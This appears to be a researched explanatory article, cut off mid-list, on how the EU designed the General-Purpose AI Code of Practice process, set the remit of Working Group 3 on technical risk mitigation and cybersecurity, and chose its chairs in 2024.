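# How the EU set up Working Group 3 of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and chose its chairs

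## Why the AI Act needed a code, and who was first expected to write it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, using comments from a Plenary of nearly 1,000 participants. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed the experts, organised the process and divided the Plenary into four working groups. Working Group 3 covered technical measures against the most serious risks, including cybersecurity. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as Vice-Chairs.

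In June 2024, before the working groups existed, press reports suggested that the model developers would draft the code and outside consultants would manage the process. That prospect alarmed people because of what the Act requires of developers and how much it leaves open.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems and applications. Large language models are the usual example. The definition leaves borderline cases unclear. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which invited people on 30 July 2024 to take part in the drafting, gives a rule of thumb. A model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data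 by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts). Later guidelines from the European Commission instead use the amount of computation. They cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) to train.

The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A provider can be a company, a public authority or a single person, and can offer the model as a download or through paid online access. The rules do not cover a model that its developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

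Some of these models come with heavier duties because of systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, which the page on the EU AI Act's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model.

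No regulator could apply that test quickly to every new release, so the Act has a numerical shortcut. If training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Compute is only a proxy for danger. As the European AI Office explained in the call, a provider above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The threshold was meant to change as the technology developed, and the Commission is now reviewing it.

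### What Articles 53 and 55 require, and what they leave open

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

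The later work of Working Group 3 stems from Article 55, which adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

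A company's engineers could read all of this and still not know what to build. The Act does not specify which safeguards are enough for a model that might help someone make a weapon, or how well a company must protect its model against theft for the protection to be "adequate". The Code was supposed to supply that detail.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Together with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, the Office must aim for a code that covers at least Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, the code would identify the types of risk and set out measures to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. The code should contain clear objectives and, where appropriate, indicators for measuring progress. Under the wording in force in 2024, the AI Office and the Board would then assess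 whether the code was adequate. A 2026 amendment moved that assessment to the Commission. The Commission may also approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that gives the code "general validity" across the Union.

Article 56 specifies who may take part in drawing up the code but does not name a drafter. This left the AI Office with a great deal of freedom, which gave its critics considerable cause for concern.

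A provider can ignore the Code without breaking the law, but one that follows it may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Such a standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. None existed in 2024, so a lenient code would in practice have meant lenient law for every provider that signed it. Complying with a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met its obligations, whereas adherence to a code is evidence that the regulator still weighs case by case. A provider that follows neither must devise its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" and defend them before the Commission. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission also considers commitments under a code when it sets fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

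The Act set the timetable for the Code. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties of model providers were to apply a year later. Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025 so that the AI Office and the Board could assess it and providers could decide whether to sign before their duties began. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules, which gave providers a reason to cooperate.

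Not everyone thought the hurry made sense. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models would begin only in August 2026, and *EU AI Act's staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality*, an article by the regulatory news service MLex, described the rules as "toothless" until then. Still, the AI Office could not change the date. The office was also barely set up, as the Commission had founded it in January 2024 and its internal units began work on 16 June.

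### Why lawmakers chose a code over detailed rules

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the law was being negotiated, both halves of the EU legislature rushed to add some, though neither proposed codes of practice. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the requirements for high-risk AI systems to cover general-purpose systems too if the Commission later adopted an act extending them. The European Parliament wanted a separate and fuller set of statutory duties.

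In their 2024 opinion article *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Zenner and Kutterer recall that France, Germany and Italy thought it premature to regulate the models underneath AI products and feared for European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament, by contrast, feared market concentration and violations of fundamental rights. In November 2023 the three governments circulated an informal paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. In the final negotiations the following month, lawmakers compromised on binding duties in general terms, with codes and technical standards to fill in the detail.

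Zenner and Kutterer credit Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, with pressing for this instrument. Kai Zenner was well placed to know, having worked on the negotiations as an aide to the German MEP Axel Voss, but the talks were private and there is no public record to check the account against.

The choice was politically convenient, but there was also a decent argument for it. A group of experts can revise a code in months, while Parliament and Council need years to amend a regulation, and nobody in 2023 could be confident which safety measures would still be sensible by 2026. The Commission is already reviewing the compute threshold, one of the few specific numbers in the Act, which suggests lawmakers were right to be wary of including more.

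Critics saw the compromise as a retreat. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the negotiators severely weakened the binding obligations and left important protections to a voluntary document. On this reading, flexibility mostly helps those with the staff to keep lobbying after the law has passed. The compromise can be both flexible and a retreat, and which description fits better depends heavily on who drafts the code.

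Breton's model was the Code of Practice on Disinformation, first published in 2018, under which online platforms make commitments against false and misleading content. According to Zenner and Kutterer, many auditors of that first version had the impression that the companies had committed to the minimum, and too late. After a stern review, Commission officials pushed the companies to do better, included civil society in the discussions and pressured the participants into appointing an independent academic to chair the revision. The stronger code followed in 2022. Zenner and Kutterer also write that the AI Office used this experience as a blueprint for the AI code. If so, the first reports about the AI Office's plans were a surprise, because the plans seemed much closer to the 2018 process.

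### The dispute of June and July 2024

The plan became public through press accounts that did not quite agree on who would draft the code. On 2 July the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that external consultants would manage the drafting process and support the AI Office, in Bertuzzi (2024), *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models to external consultants*. The summary of a podcast with the technology editor Eliza Gkritsi, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, refers to reports that the Commission would hand the drafting to the industry itself, along with a consulting firm it had yet to choose. The same summary also says that the consulting firm would do the drafting, with the providers "heavily involved". Neither version gave civil society a clear place, and campaign groups complained about the secrecy and warned of self-regulation.

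A group of members of the European Parliament then wrote to the Commission, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reports that they mainly objected to the Commission's plan to "initially involve only interested providers", who could then define the practices "on their own terms".

The MEPs objected to the Commission shutting others out initially, and did not claim that it would do so for good. Their complaint was reasonable, since whoever writes the first draft decides what the later arguments are about. With only nine months to finish the code, a civil society group that joined at the second draft would have had little time to reopen basic decisions. The MEPs also warned that the companies with the most to contribute already dominated the market, and that a process they influenced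 in isolation could produce a narrow and short-sighted code. They added that a code written this way would carry less weight abroad, where they hoped it would shape the governance of AI.

The conflict of interest was sharper than in ordinary lobbying, where a company still has to persuade a legislator. A company that drafts the code directly sets the standard the regulator will later use to assess it.

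Critics understated the case for starting with providers. The Code is written for providers and only they can sign it, and a voluntary code that none of them signs is nearly worthless. In 2024 a handful of companies also had much of the practical knowledge about testing and securing the largest models, and outsiders who drafted without it risked demanding measures that do not work.

The Act's wording also favoured providers, so a process that began with them would probably have been lawful. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia, industry and independent experts "may support the process". Similarly, in the version of Recital 116 on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and experts. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that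 precede the Act's articles.

The companies could lawfully draft the code, but that is a weak argument for letting them, and the same texts also contain support for the other side. Recital 116 gives a diverse set of perspectives as a reason for consulting outsiders, and Article 56 requires the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that take due account of all interested parties, "including affected persons". The companies' expertise means that the drafters need to talk to them early and often, but it doesn't follow that the companies should be the drafters.

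Breton replied quickly to the letter, saying that participation would be based on an open call to providers, civil society, academia, industry and copyright holders. Bertuzzi (2024) reported his reply in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* on 11 July, the same day ANSA reported on the letter. Bertuzzi understood that the call might come as early as the following week, but the AI Office published it on 30 July.

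By then the arrangement differed greatly from the one in the reports. Eligible outsiders could take part from the beginning, and the first draft would be based on a public consultation. The AI Office would appoint independent experts as Chairs to write the drafts. The contractor would now provide only logistical support, although *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the firms that won the contract were later the subject of a conflict-of-interest complaint to the European Ombudsman. Providers kept one privilege, a separate workshop with the Chairs in each drafting round.

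It is hard to tell how much of this the MEPs achieved. Breton's quick reply could mean that the Commission gave way under pressure, but it could equally mean that the Commission was already preparing an open call and had let the press describe an earlier idea. The disinformation code would have inclined officials towards an independent chair in any case. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the outcome could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access to the drafters. Zenner and Kutterer, writing after the call, still expected the companies to dominate the drafting because of those extra workshops. They thought the balance of the process would depend on the independence of the people the AI Office was about to appoint.

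## The call of 30 July 2024 and the mandate of Working Group 3

A single sixteen-page document set out the rules for choosing the Chairs and for everyone else who wanted to take part. The AI Office closed applications on 25 August, so applicants had less than four weeks, in the middle of the summer holidays, to gather the required evidence. They used the same online form to apply to join the Plenary and to volunteer as a Chair.

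### From public consultation to closing plenary

Drafting was to start from the responses to the public consultation, which the AI Office opened on the same day as the call. Respondents answered a set of questions and could attach their own documents. People who did not qualify for the Plenary could therefore comment before drafting began.

The European AI Office planned a kick-off Plenary for September 2024 to brief participants on each working group's topics. The Chairs would then write a first draft from the consultation responses and send it to the groups. Three drafting rounds would follow. In each, the working groups would meet online to discuss the current text, and participants could comment during the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The Chairs would work the comments into the next version. The process would end in April 2025 with a plenary to present the finished Code. The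 AI Office also promised to involve the member states closely throughout, and it could invite other public bodies as observers. By March 2025, the timetable on the European Commission's web page about the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had slipped to May at the earliest.

The Commission was not entirely consistent about whose draft this would be. Under the call, the Chairs would write it. But according to a press release of the same day, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2024), answers to the consultation would feed into "the Commission's upcoming draft". The press release may simply have been loosely worded.

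Companies that provided models had workshops in addition to their seats in the Plenary. The AI Office justified the workshops on the grounds that providers were the Code's main addressees. It also promised transparency, for example by sharing minutes with all Plenary participants. If the minutes are detailed enough, a campaign group can learn what a company argued, but it cannot respond during the workshop. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, so providers could talk to the drafters about three weeks before the first draft came out.

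Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, later concluded that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Both groups oppose corporate lobbying, so their conclusion is unsurprising, but the call supports it on this point because the extra access was part of the design from the start.

The closing plenary also favoured providers, because only they could state there whether they expected to use the Code. The Code needed their signatures to matter, so the Chairs would have to write with that meeting in mind. Providers were under pressure too, because the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed. The call is inconsistent about how firm that threat was. On one page the Commission "may" provide such rules, as in the Act, and a few pages later it "will".

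### Who could join, and on what proof

Every organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of bodies that try to influence EU policy. The other conditions depended on the type of applicant.

Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Offering a model on the EU market was enough. A company that did not yet offer one there could point to a model it had released elsewhere, together with genuine steps towards operating in the EU, such as setting up an office or naming a legal representative. To join the workshops, providers also had to assess for themselves whether they met the Act's definition and supply evidence.

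Other businesses, including trade associations and companies that build products on someone else's model, needed a link to the EU as well, but a partnership or commercial agreement there could be enough. They also had to show a legitimate interest in the Code, for example through a mission statement, articles of association or a track record in the field.

Civil society and rightsholder organisations had to meet stricter requirements. They needed an establishment or physical presence in the EU, and plans for one did not count. They also had to show that they had a legitimate interest and represented a wider group that the Code would affect. The AI Office encouraged organisations that did not meet these requirements to work through one that did.

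Academics and other independent experts did not need a presence in the EU. They had to show expertise in at least one working group's topic through publications, qualifications, research projects, awards or similar evidence. They took part as individuals rather than on behalf of their employers.

The AI Office reasoned that organisations with a stake in the EU market should take part because the Act governs that market, but that expertise does not depend on where someone lives. This was sensible, but the results were uneven. An American company with serious plans for a European launch could join, while an American consumer group with no European office could not, at least under its own name. The exemption for experts was valuable to Working Group 3 because many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU, as Zenner and Kutterer noted that August. A residence rule would have excluded the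 group's eventual Chair.

### Four groups and one sentence for Working Group 3

Participants could join as many of the four working groups as they liked, provided they actively followed the meetings. The AI Office divided the subject as follows:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, for all providers of general-purpose models.
- Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, including model evaluation and adversarial testing.
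- Working Group 3 covered technical measures to mitigate systemic risks.
- Working Group 4 covered risk management and governance inside the companies, including the reporting of serious incidents.

The remit of Working Group 3 was "identifying and detailing relevant technical risk mitigation measures", including cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Mitigation means making harm less likely or less severe once someone has recognised the risk. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the Chairs and Vice-Chairs published that November, gives examples of what a provider can do: change how the model behaves, put safeguards around it when a product uses it, or give other people tools to defend themselves.

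The leaders of Working Group 3 had a lot of discretion. Their remit listed no measures and set no required level of safety. They also had no proposal from the AI Office to start from, whereas Working Group 2 would begin with the Office's proposed taxonomy of systemic risks. The AI Office did want the whole Code to take account of international documents such as the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023.

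Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The call does not explicitly match each duty to a working group, but the groups' remits repeat the Act's wording closely enough for readers to do so.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Working group that received it |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 2 |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 2 for assessment, 3 for technical mitigation, 4 for internal policies and procedures |
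| (c) Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | 4 |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 3 |

Each of the three groups therefore had one duty largely to itself and shared (b) with the others. Dividing the work was practical, since hundreds of people cannot usefully discuss everything at once and specialists in testing models are often not specialists in securing servers. But a provider manages risk as one process, in which it tests the model, judges how dangerous it is, adds safeguards and tests it again. The AI Office's own consultation put risk taxonomy, assessment and mitigation in one section of questions.

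### An illustration: the theft of a model's weights

The theft of a model's weights illustrates how the division would work, though the call doesn't use this example. Weights are a model's parameters, which a provider stores as files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it and can try to strip out its safeguards, and the provider has no reliable way to get the copy back. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers that cybersecurity should address.

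Working Group 2 would have to decide where model theft belongs in the taxonomy and how a provider should test what a thief could do with the model. Working Group 3 would specify the protections, such as encryption, limits on who can access the files, and physical security for the servers. Working Group 4 would cover who at the provider is responsible for security and how the provider reports a theft to the AI Office.

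Deciding how strong the protections should be is harder. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs better security than one that could not, so Working Group 3 cannot set the level of protection until Working Group 2 has defined levels of danger. This problem was already present in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which required security measures to be proportional to "tiers of severity" but still had an open question in its section on risk assessment about what those tiers would be.

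Testing a company's defences is also hard to assign to one group. Paying experts to try to steal the weights is adversarial testing, which seems to belong to Working Group 2, but it checks a safeguard that belongs to Working Group 3. Screening employees to prevent theft of the weights looks like company policy, which would place it in Working Group 4. The first draft lists both under technical mitigation. It lists the preparation of corrective measures for serious incidents under governance, although cutting off an intruder's access is an engineering job. Several of these measures could reasonably have been classified differently.

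The split also made more work for participants, whom the AI Office did not pay. A small organisation worried about stolen models would have had to follow three working groups, while a large provider could send a different specialist to each. By July 2025 the drafters had put the protections against theft and unauthorised access in a single commitment in the final chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

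The AI Office had planned to designate one Chair to consolidate the drafts of all four groups and keep them coherent, in close cooperation with the office. The call does not make clear whether this would be one of the four group Chairs or an additional person. Zenner and Kutterer, who seem to have expected a Chair and a Vice-Chair for each group, imagined a ninth person in this role. In the end the AI Office designated nobody, so the groups had to settle the boundaries between their work among themselves.

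### The Chair's job and who could apply for it

According to the AI Office, the Chairs' main task was to synthesise submissions, moderate discussions and "facilitate the delivery of quality and efficient drafting". They might also set agendas, schedule discussions, monitor progress and report regularly. But under the same document, the Chairs were also to write the first draft and revise it in every round, so Zenner and Kutterer's description of them as "de facto pen holders" is more accurate.

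The Chairs had considerable power because the AI Office hoped for consensus but set no vote or other procedure for resolving disagreements. The final text was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. A Chair who received incompatible demands would have to choose between them or find a wording vague enough for both. The contractor's role was also a little larger than "logistical support" suggests. The call's examples include "consolidating inputs", and whoever summarizes hundreds of comments influences what the Chairs notice.

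Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the European AI Office set three criteria for choosing among them. The first was expertise in the topics of "any of the four Working Groups", which candidates could show through professional experience, publications or academic posts. Read literally, this did not require candidates for Working Group 3 to have expertise in that group's own topics. Candidates also had to be able to do the job, ideally with experience of moderating large discussions and synthesising comments from many parties. Finally, they had to be independent, with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and commit to acting in the public interest.

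The list was open-ended. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs wrote that the selection also aimed for geographical and gender diversity. The call mentions neither, though people familiar with EU appointments would have expected both.

The posts were unpaid, and those chosen had to be available every week, with some intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025. Few people can do that without a salary from another job. The arrangement suited professors, whose universities often treat such work as public service, and staff of research institutes and think tanks whose employers would let them do it in working hours. A freelance security consultant would have had to give up paid work, and a small charity might have had nobody to cover for a colleague who took a post.

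The independence requirement probably affected Working Group 3 more than the others, because in 2024 most of the engineers who had protected the weights of a leading model worked for the companies that the Code was meant to guide, and many owned shares in them. Some who had left would still have owned shares. After the dispute of June and July, the AI Office could hardly have let such people write the rules. But excluding them made it likely that the group's leaders would know the subject from research or policy and depend on providers for much of the practical detail. This strengthens the case for the provider workshops, but it is also a reason to worry about how much influence the workshops gave the companies.

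The requirement left much to the AI Office's judgement. It covered only interests that "could affect" independence, and it set no threshold for past consulting work, research grants from AI companies or a stake in a start-up. "Other interest" is even vaguer. A provider could fairly question the impartiality of a researcher who has campaigned for strict rules on advanced AI, even if that researcher has no money at stake.

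Because the Commission did not pay the Chairs, their independence was harder to judge. An employer or funder usually pays a Chair instead, and some of these have strong views on AI regulation. Candidates had to submit a CV and declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code, which should have alerted the AI Office to such ties. The public had no similar assurance, because the AI Office said only that the successful candidates' declarations and CVs "might be made publicly available".

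## The appointment of the chairs and the opening plenary, August to September 2024

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in the Code by the time applications closed on 25 August, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), a notice of 6 September. That total covers everyone who filled in the form, and the notice gives no separate figure for people who wanted to be a Chair. When the notice came out, the AI Office had a little over three weeks to choose the leaders of four working groups before the opening plenary, set for 30 September, and it was still checking whether the other applicants were eligible.

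### Advice, a missed date and a question from Parliament

In their August article, Zenner and Kutterer wanted the AI Office to choose the Chairs on merit, by which they meant strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models, combined with practical experience of running committees at European or international level. Asking for committee experience was sensible, because even an excellent researcher would make a poor Chair if they could not run an online meeting of several hundred people.

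They also wanted strong EU representation, because the Code should focus on EU values, and a significant number of internationally renowned experts. They thought such experts would make a successful outcome more likely, give the Code legitimacy and make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the process, and wrote that many had already applied. With the eight or nine posts they seem to have expected, every non-European appointed would have visibly displaced a European. The AI Office eventually appointed 13 people, which made the trade-off easier.

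Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments in mid-September, but none came. On 24 September the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) gave the number of consultation responses but did not mention Chairs. Like the press release of 30 July, it treated the drafting as the Commission's own work.

By then three members of the European Parliament had put a question for written answer to the Commission. They were Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right EPP group; Svenja Hahn, a German liberal; and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. They asked how the Commission was selecting the Chairs and how the Chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so little time, Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that they had doubts about the leaders' international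 expertise.

The three had raised a similar concern in an earlier question, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024), when they asked about the choice of the AI Office's head. They thought the head should be an international expert with a proven track record. Their parties disagree about much of AI policy, so the question was hard to dismiss as partisan. It had some connection to the Euronews article, though, since Zenner ran Voss's office.

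*EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that a change in Commission leadership might have disrupted the process, which could explain the delay. The change was probably Breton's resignation as commissioner on 16 September, just when the appointments were due. But a new, small office with hundreds of applications to check could also simply have run late.

The Commission had not answered the MEPs by 30 September, according to Kroet. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's records, lists a question about the appointment of the Chairs and Vice-Chairs on its page *Written questions of Svenja HAHN*, dated 5 December 2024. That could be the formal entry for the September question or a second attempt. Either way, the MEPs got no answer before the appointments were made.

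### The 13 experts

The Commission named the experts on 30 September, the day of the plenary. The fuller version of the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* lists them with their nationalities.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain), Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Rishi Bommasani (US), Céline Castets-Renard (France) |
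| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Marta Ziosi (Italy), Alexander Zacherl (Germany) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Markus Anderljung (Sweden), Anka Reuel (Germany) |

Working Group 1 had two Co-Chairs because it covered two subjects, transparency and copyright. Oliver, an AI researcher, took the first, and Peukert, a law professor, took the second. Samwald is an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, and Schaake is a former MEP who had moved to Stanford. None of the 13 received the coordinating role that the call had described.

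### Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar

Bengio was the most famous person on the list. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind large language models. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

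His experience since 2023 was probably more relevant to the job than the award. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, a group of academics would summarise existing research, with advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries. Seventy-five experts wrote the resulting International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, with support from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Bengio had therefore recently done much of what the AI Office wanted from a Chair, combining the views of many contributors to a deadline while governments followed the work.

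The British commission for the scientific report ruled out policy recommendations, whereas the Code had to tell companies what to do. The report could describe a disagreement among experts without resolving it, but the Code's drafters had to choose a side, or at least a wording.

Privitera was the Lead Writer of the same report. He founded and runs the KIRA Center, an independent AI policy non-profit in Berlin. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* introduced him as someone who had been working on AI risk management in Germany. He was the only one of the three with an EU nationality and the only one whose employer was in the EU.

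Rajkumar was a doctoral candidate in AI at the University of Cambridge. He had been a senior policy adviser to the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and in that post he co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Before that he had been a researcher at Mila and a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco.

Bengio was thus already connected to both of his Vice-Chairs, to Privitera through the report and to Rajkumar through Mila. All three were also connected to the British government's AI safety work, which produced the report and the institute. So were people outside Working Group 3, since Zacherl had helped to build the institute's technical research team and Oliver sat on the report's international advisory panel.

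These connections were useful because the group had to produce a first draft within weeks, and people who have written a long document together already know how the others work. The drawback is that people from the same circle tend to share assumptions about which risks are serious and which evidence counts. An engineer from a small European developer or a specialist in fundamental rights might have challenged those assumptions from inside the group, but such people had to do so from the Plenary.

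When he accepted the earlier commission, Bengio said it was essential "to establish the scientific lay of the land" before countries could start to collaborate. According to Bertuzzi (2025), *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*, he thought the Code's purpose should be to create a level playing field among providers and to foster innovation in AI safety. The second aim goes beyond explaining the law to companies and suggests that Bengio hoped the Code would also improve safety methods.

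### How the choice fits the criteria

Bengio and Privitera were about as well qualified as anyone available to synthesise submissions and moderate large discussions, as the call required. Rajkumar added experience in government, where people have to turn technical advice into something officials can use.

The appointees' subject expertise was a less complete fit. The group's remit included cybersecurity, but none of the three profiles mentions work in computer security. The profiles are only a paragraph long and may leave things out, and the call's wording on expertise was loose enough to allow the appointments. Still, the AI Office gave Working Group 1 a specialist for each of its two subjects, and it could have done the same for Working Group 3.

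In April 2025 an article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for debate on constitutional law, objected that academics were leading the drafting and that many of them lacked legal expertise or experience in writing technical standards. It did not dispute their technical knowledge. The description fits Working Group 3, since the only law professors among the 13 were the two responsible for copyright. Whether this was a mistake depends on the group's purpose. Lawyers can make a clause enforceable, but they could not have said which safeguards work, and the AI Office could supply legal advice more easily than deep learning expertise.

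Independence is harder to judge from outside, because a profile would not normally reveal shares or consulting fees. None of the three profiles names a provider of general-purpose models among past or present employers, whereas Zacherl's lists earlier work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Bengio had signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a provider might have objected to his appointment for that reason. The objection seems weak, because by 2024 most prominent AI researchers had taken a public position on the risks of such systems, and excluding them would have left the AI Office with very few candidates.

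The Commission gave the public little information to check this against. Its announcement contained the 13 profiles and a sentence on the selection criteria, but not declarations of interests, the number of candidates or the reasons for choosing one person over another. Plenary participants received slides about the applications and the selection process, and in December 2025 a researcher was asking the Commission for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents.

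The European Commission (2025) was more open when it recruited the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on enforcing the AI Act. Candidates had to declare anything that people might reasonably see as compromising their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives, and to update the declaration when those circumstances changed. In its call, the Commission promised to publish selected members' declarations on a dedicated website. The Chairs of the Code had at least as much influence as the panel over what providers must do, so there was a good case for holding them to similar rules.

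### Nationality, gender and the case for outsiders

In the announcement, the European Commission added geographical diversity and gender balance to the criteria in the call, as Zenner and Kutterer had predicted.

Ten of the 13 leaders had an EU nationality and five were women. Working Group 3 was the only group with a non-EU majority among its leaders, two of whom were Canadian and one European, and the only group led entirely by men. Bengio was the only Chair from outside the EU. With three or four leaders per group, an uneven result can easily happen by chance, and the AI Office may have considered only the overall balance. But the Chairs mostly worked within their groups, so the overall balance had little effect on the discussions in Working Group 3.

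The figure of ten also depends on counting by nationality rather than workplace. According to the affiliations in the profiles, only four of the 13 worked at institutions in the EU: Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and Privitera. Eight were at universities or think tanks in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Zacherl was independent. The EU nationals came from seven countries, none of them among the 13 member states that joined in 2004 or later. No one came from outside Europe and North America.

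Zenner and Kutterer's argument for outsiders applied particularly well to Working Group 3. Most of the companies with the largest models were American, and they could refuse to sign. A company would find it harder to call a safety measure technically naive if a Turing Award winner like Bengio had drafted it. Under the Act, codes should also take international approaches into account, and Bengio had just led the main international attempt to summarise the science. If the AI Office had required the chair to be an EU citizen, it would have had to pass over him for someone with less experience of this kind of work.

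But the Code would influence how a European authority enforces a European law. Decisions about safeguards are partly technical, but they also require judging how much risk is acceptable and how much cost is reasonable for a small company, and Europeans have to live with the results. A drafter in Montréal has no particular reason to know how a rule would affect a start-up in Paris. Critics could also attack the Code because of where its drafters lived, however good the text was.

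The case for appointing Bengio seems stronger the more others could correct the draft. EU organisations could comment on every version, and the AI Office and the member states would assess the result. Having a Vice-Chair from Berlin also helped. These checks address the worry about accountability fairly well, but they do less to address the chairs' narrow range of backgrounds. The AI Office could have widened that range through the two Vice-Chair posts and still appointed Bengio.

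### The opening plenary

The plenary took place online on 30 September. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 attendees, including model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry, civil society, academics and independent experts. Because the meeting "had a working character", the AI Office admitted only eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August. It also invited public bodies from around the world as observers.

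The AI Office had almost 1,000 applicants and nearly 1,000 attendees, so it seems to have turned few people away. However, both figures are rounded, and the Office did not publish how many applicants it rejected.

Officials explained the working groups, the timetable and the expected results, and presented the first findings of the public consultation. The AI Office had moved the consultation deadline from 10 to 18 September, according to a note in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act*. That left 12 days to prepare the findings, so they covered only the closed questions, where respondents choose from fixed answers.

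One attendee, the picture agency trade association CEPIC (2024), reported 427 respondents, of whom 32% came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% came from academia. Around 250 of the organisations were based in the EU, and at least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees. CEPIC also mentioned "over 1,000 written submissions", which contradicts its own count and the Commission's figure of almost 430.

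For Working Group 3, the results looked encouraging. About 90% of respondents supported data governance, meaning proper management of the data a model learns from, and the same share supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. CEPIC lists several other priorities with broad support:

- fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust a model's behaviour
- "unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of problematic data from a trained model
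- guardrails against misuse once a model is in use
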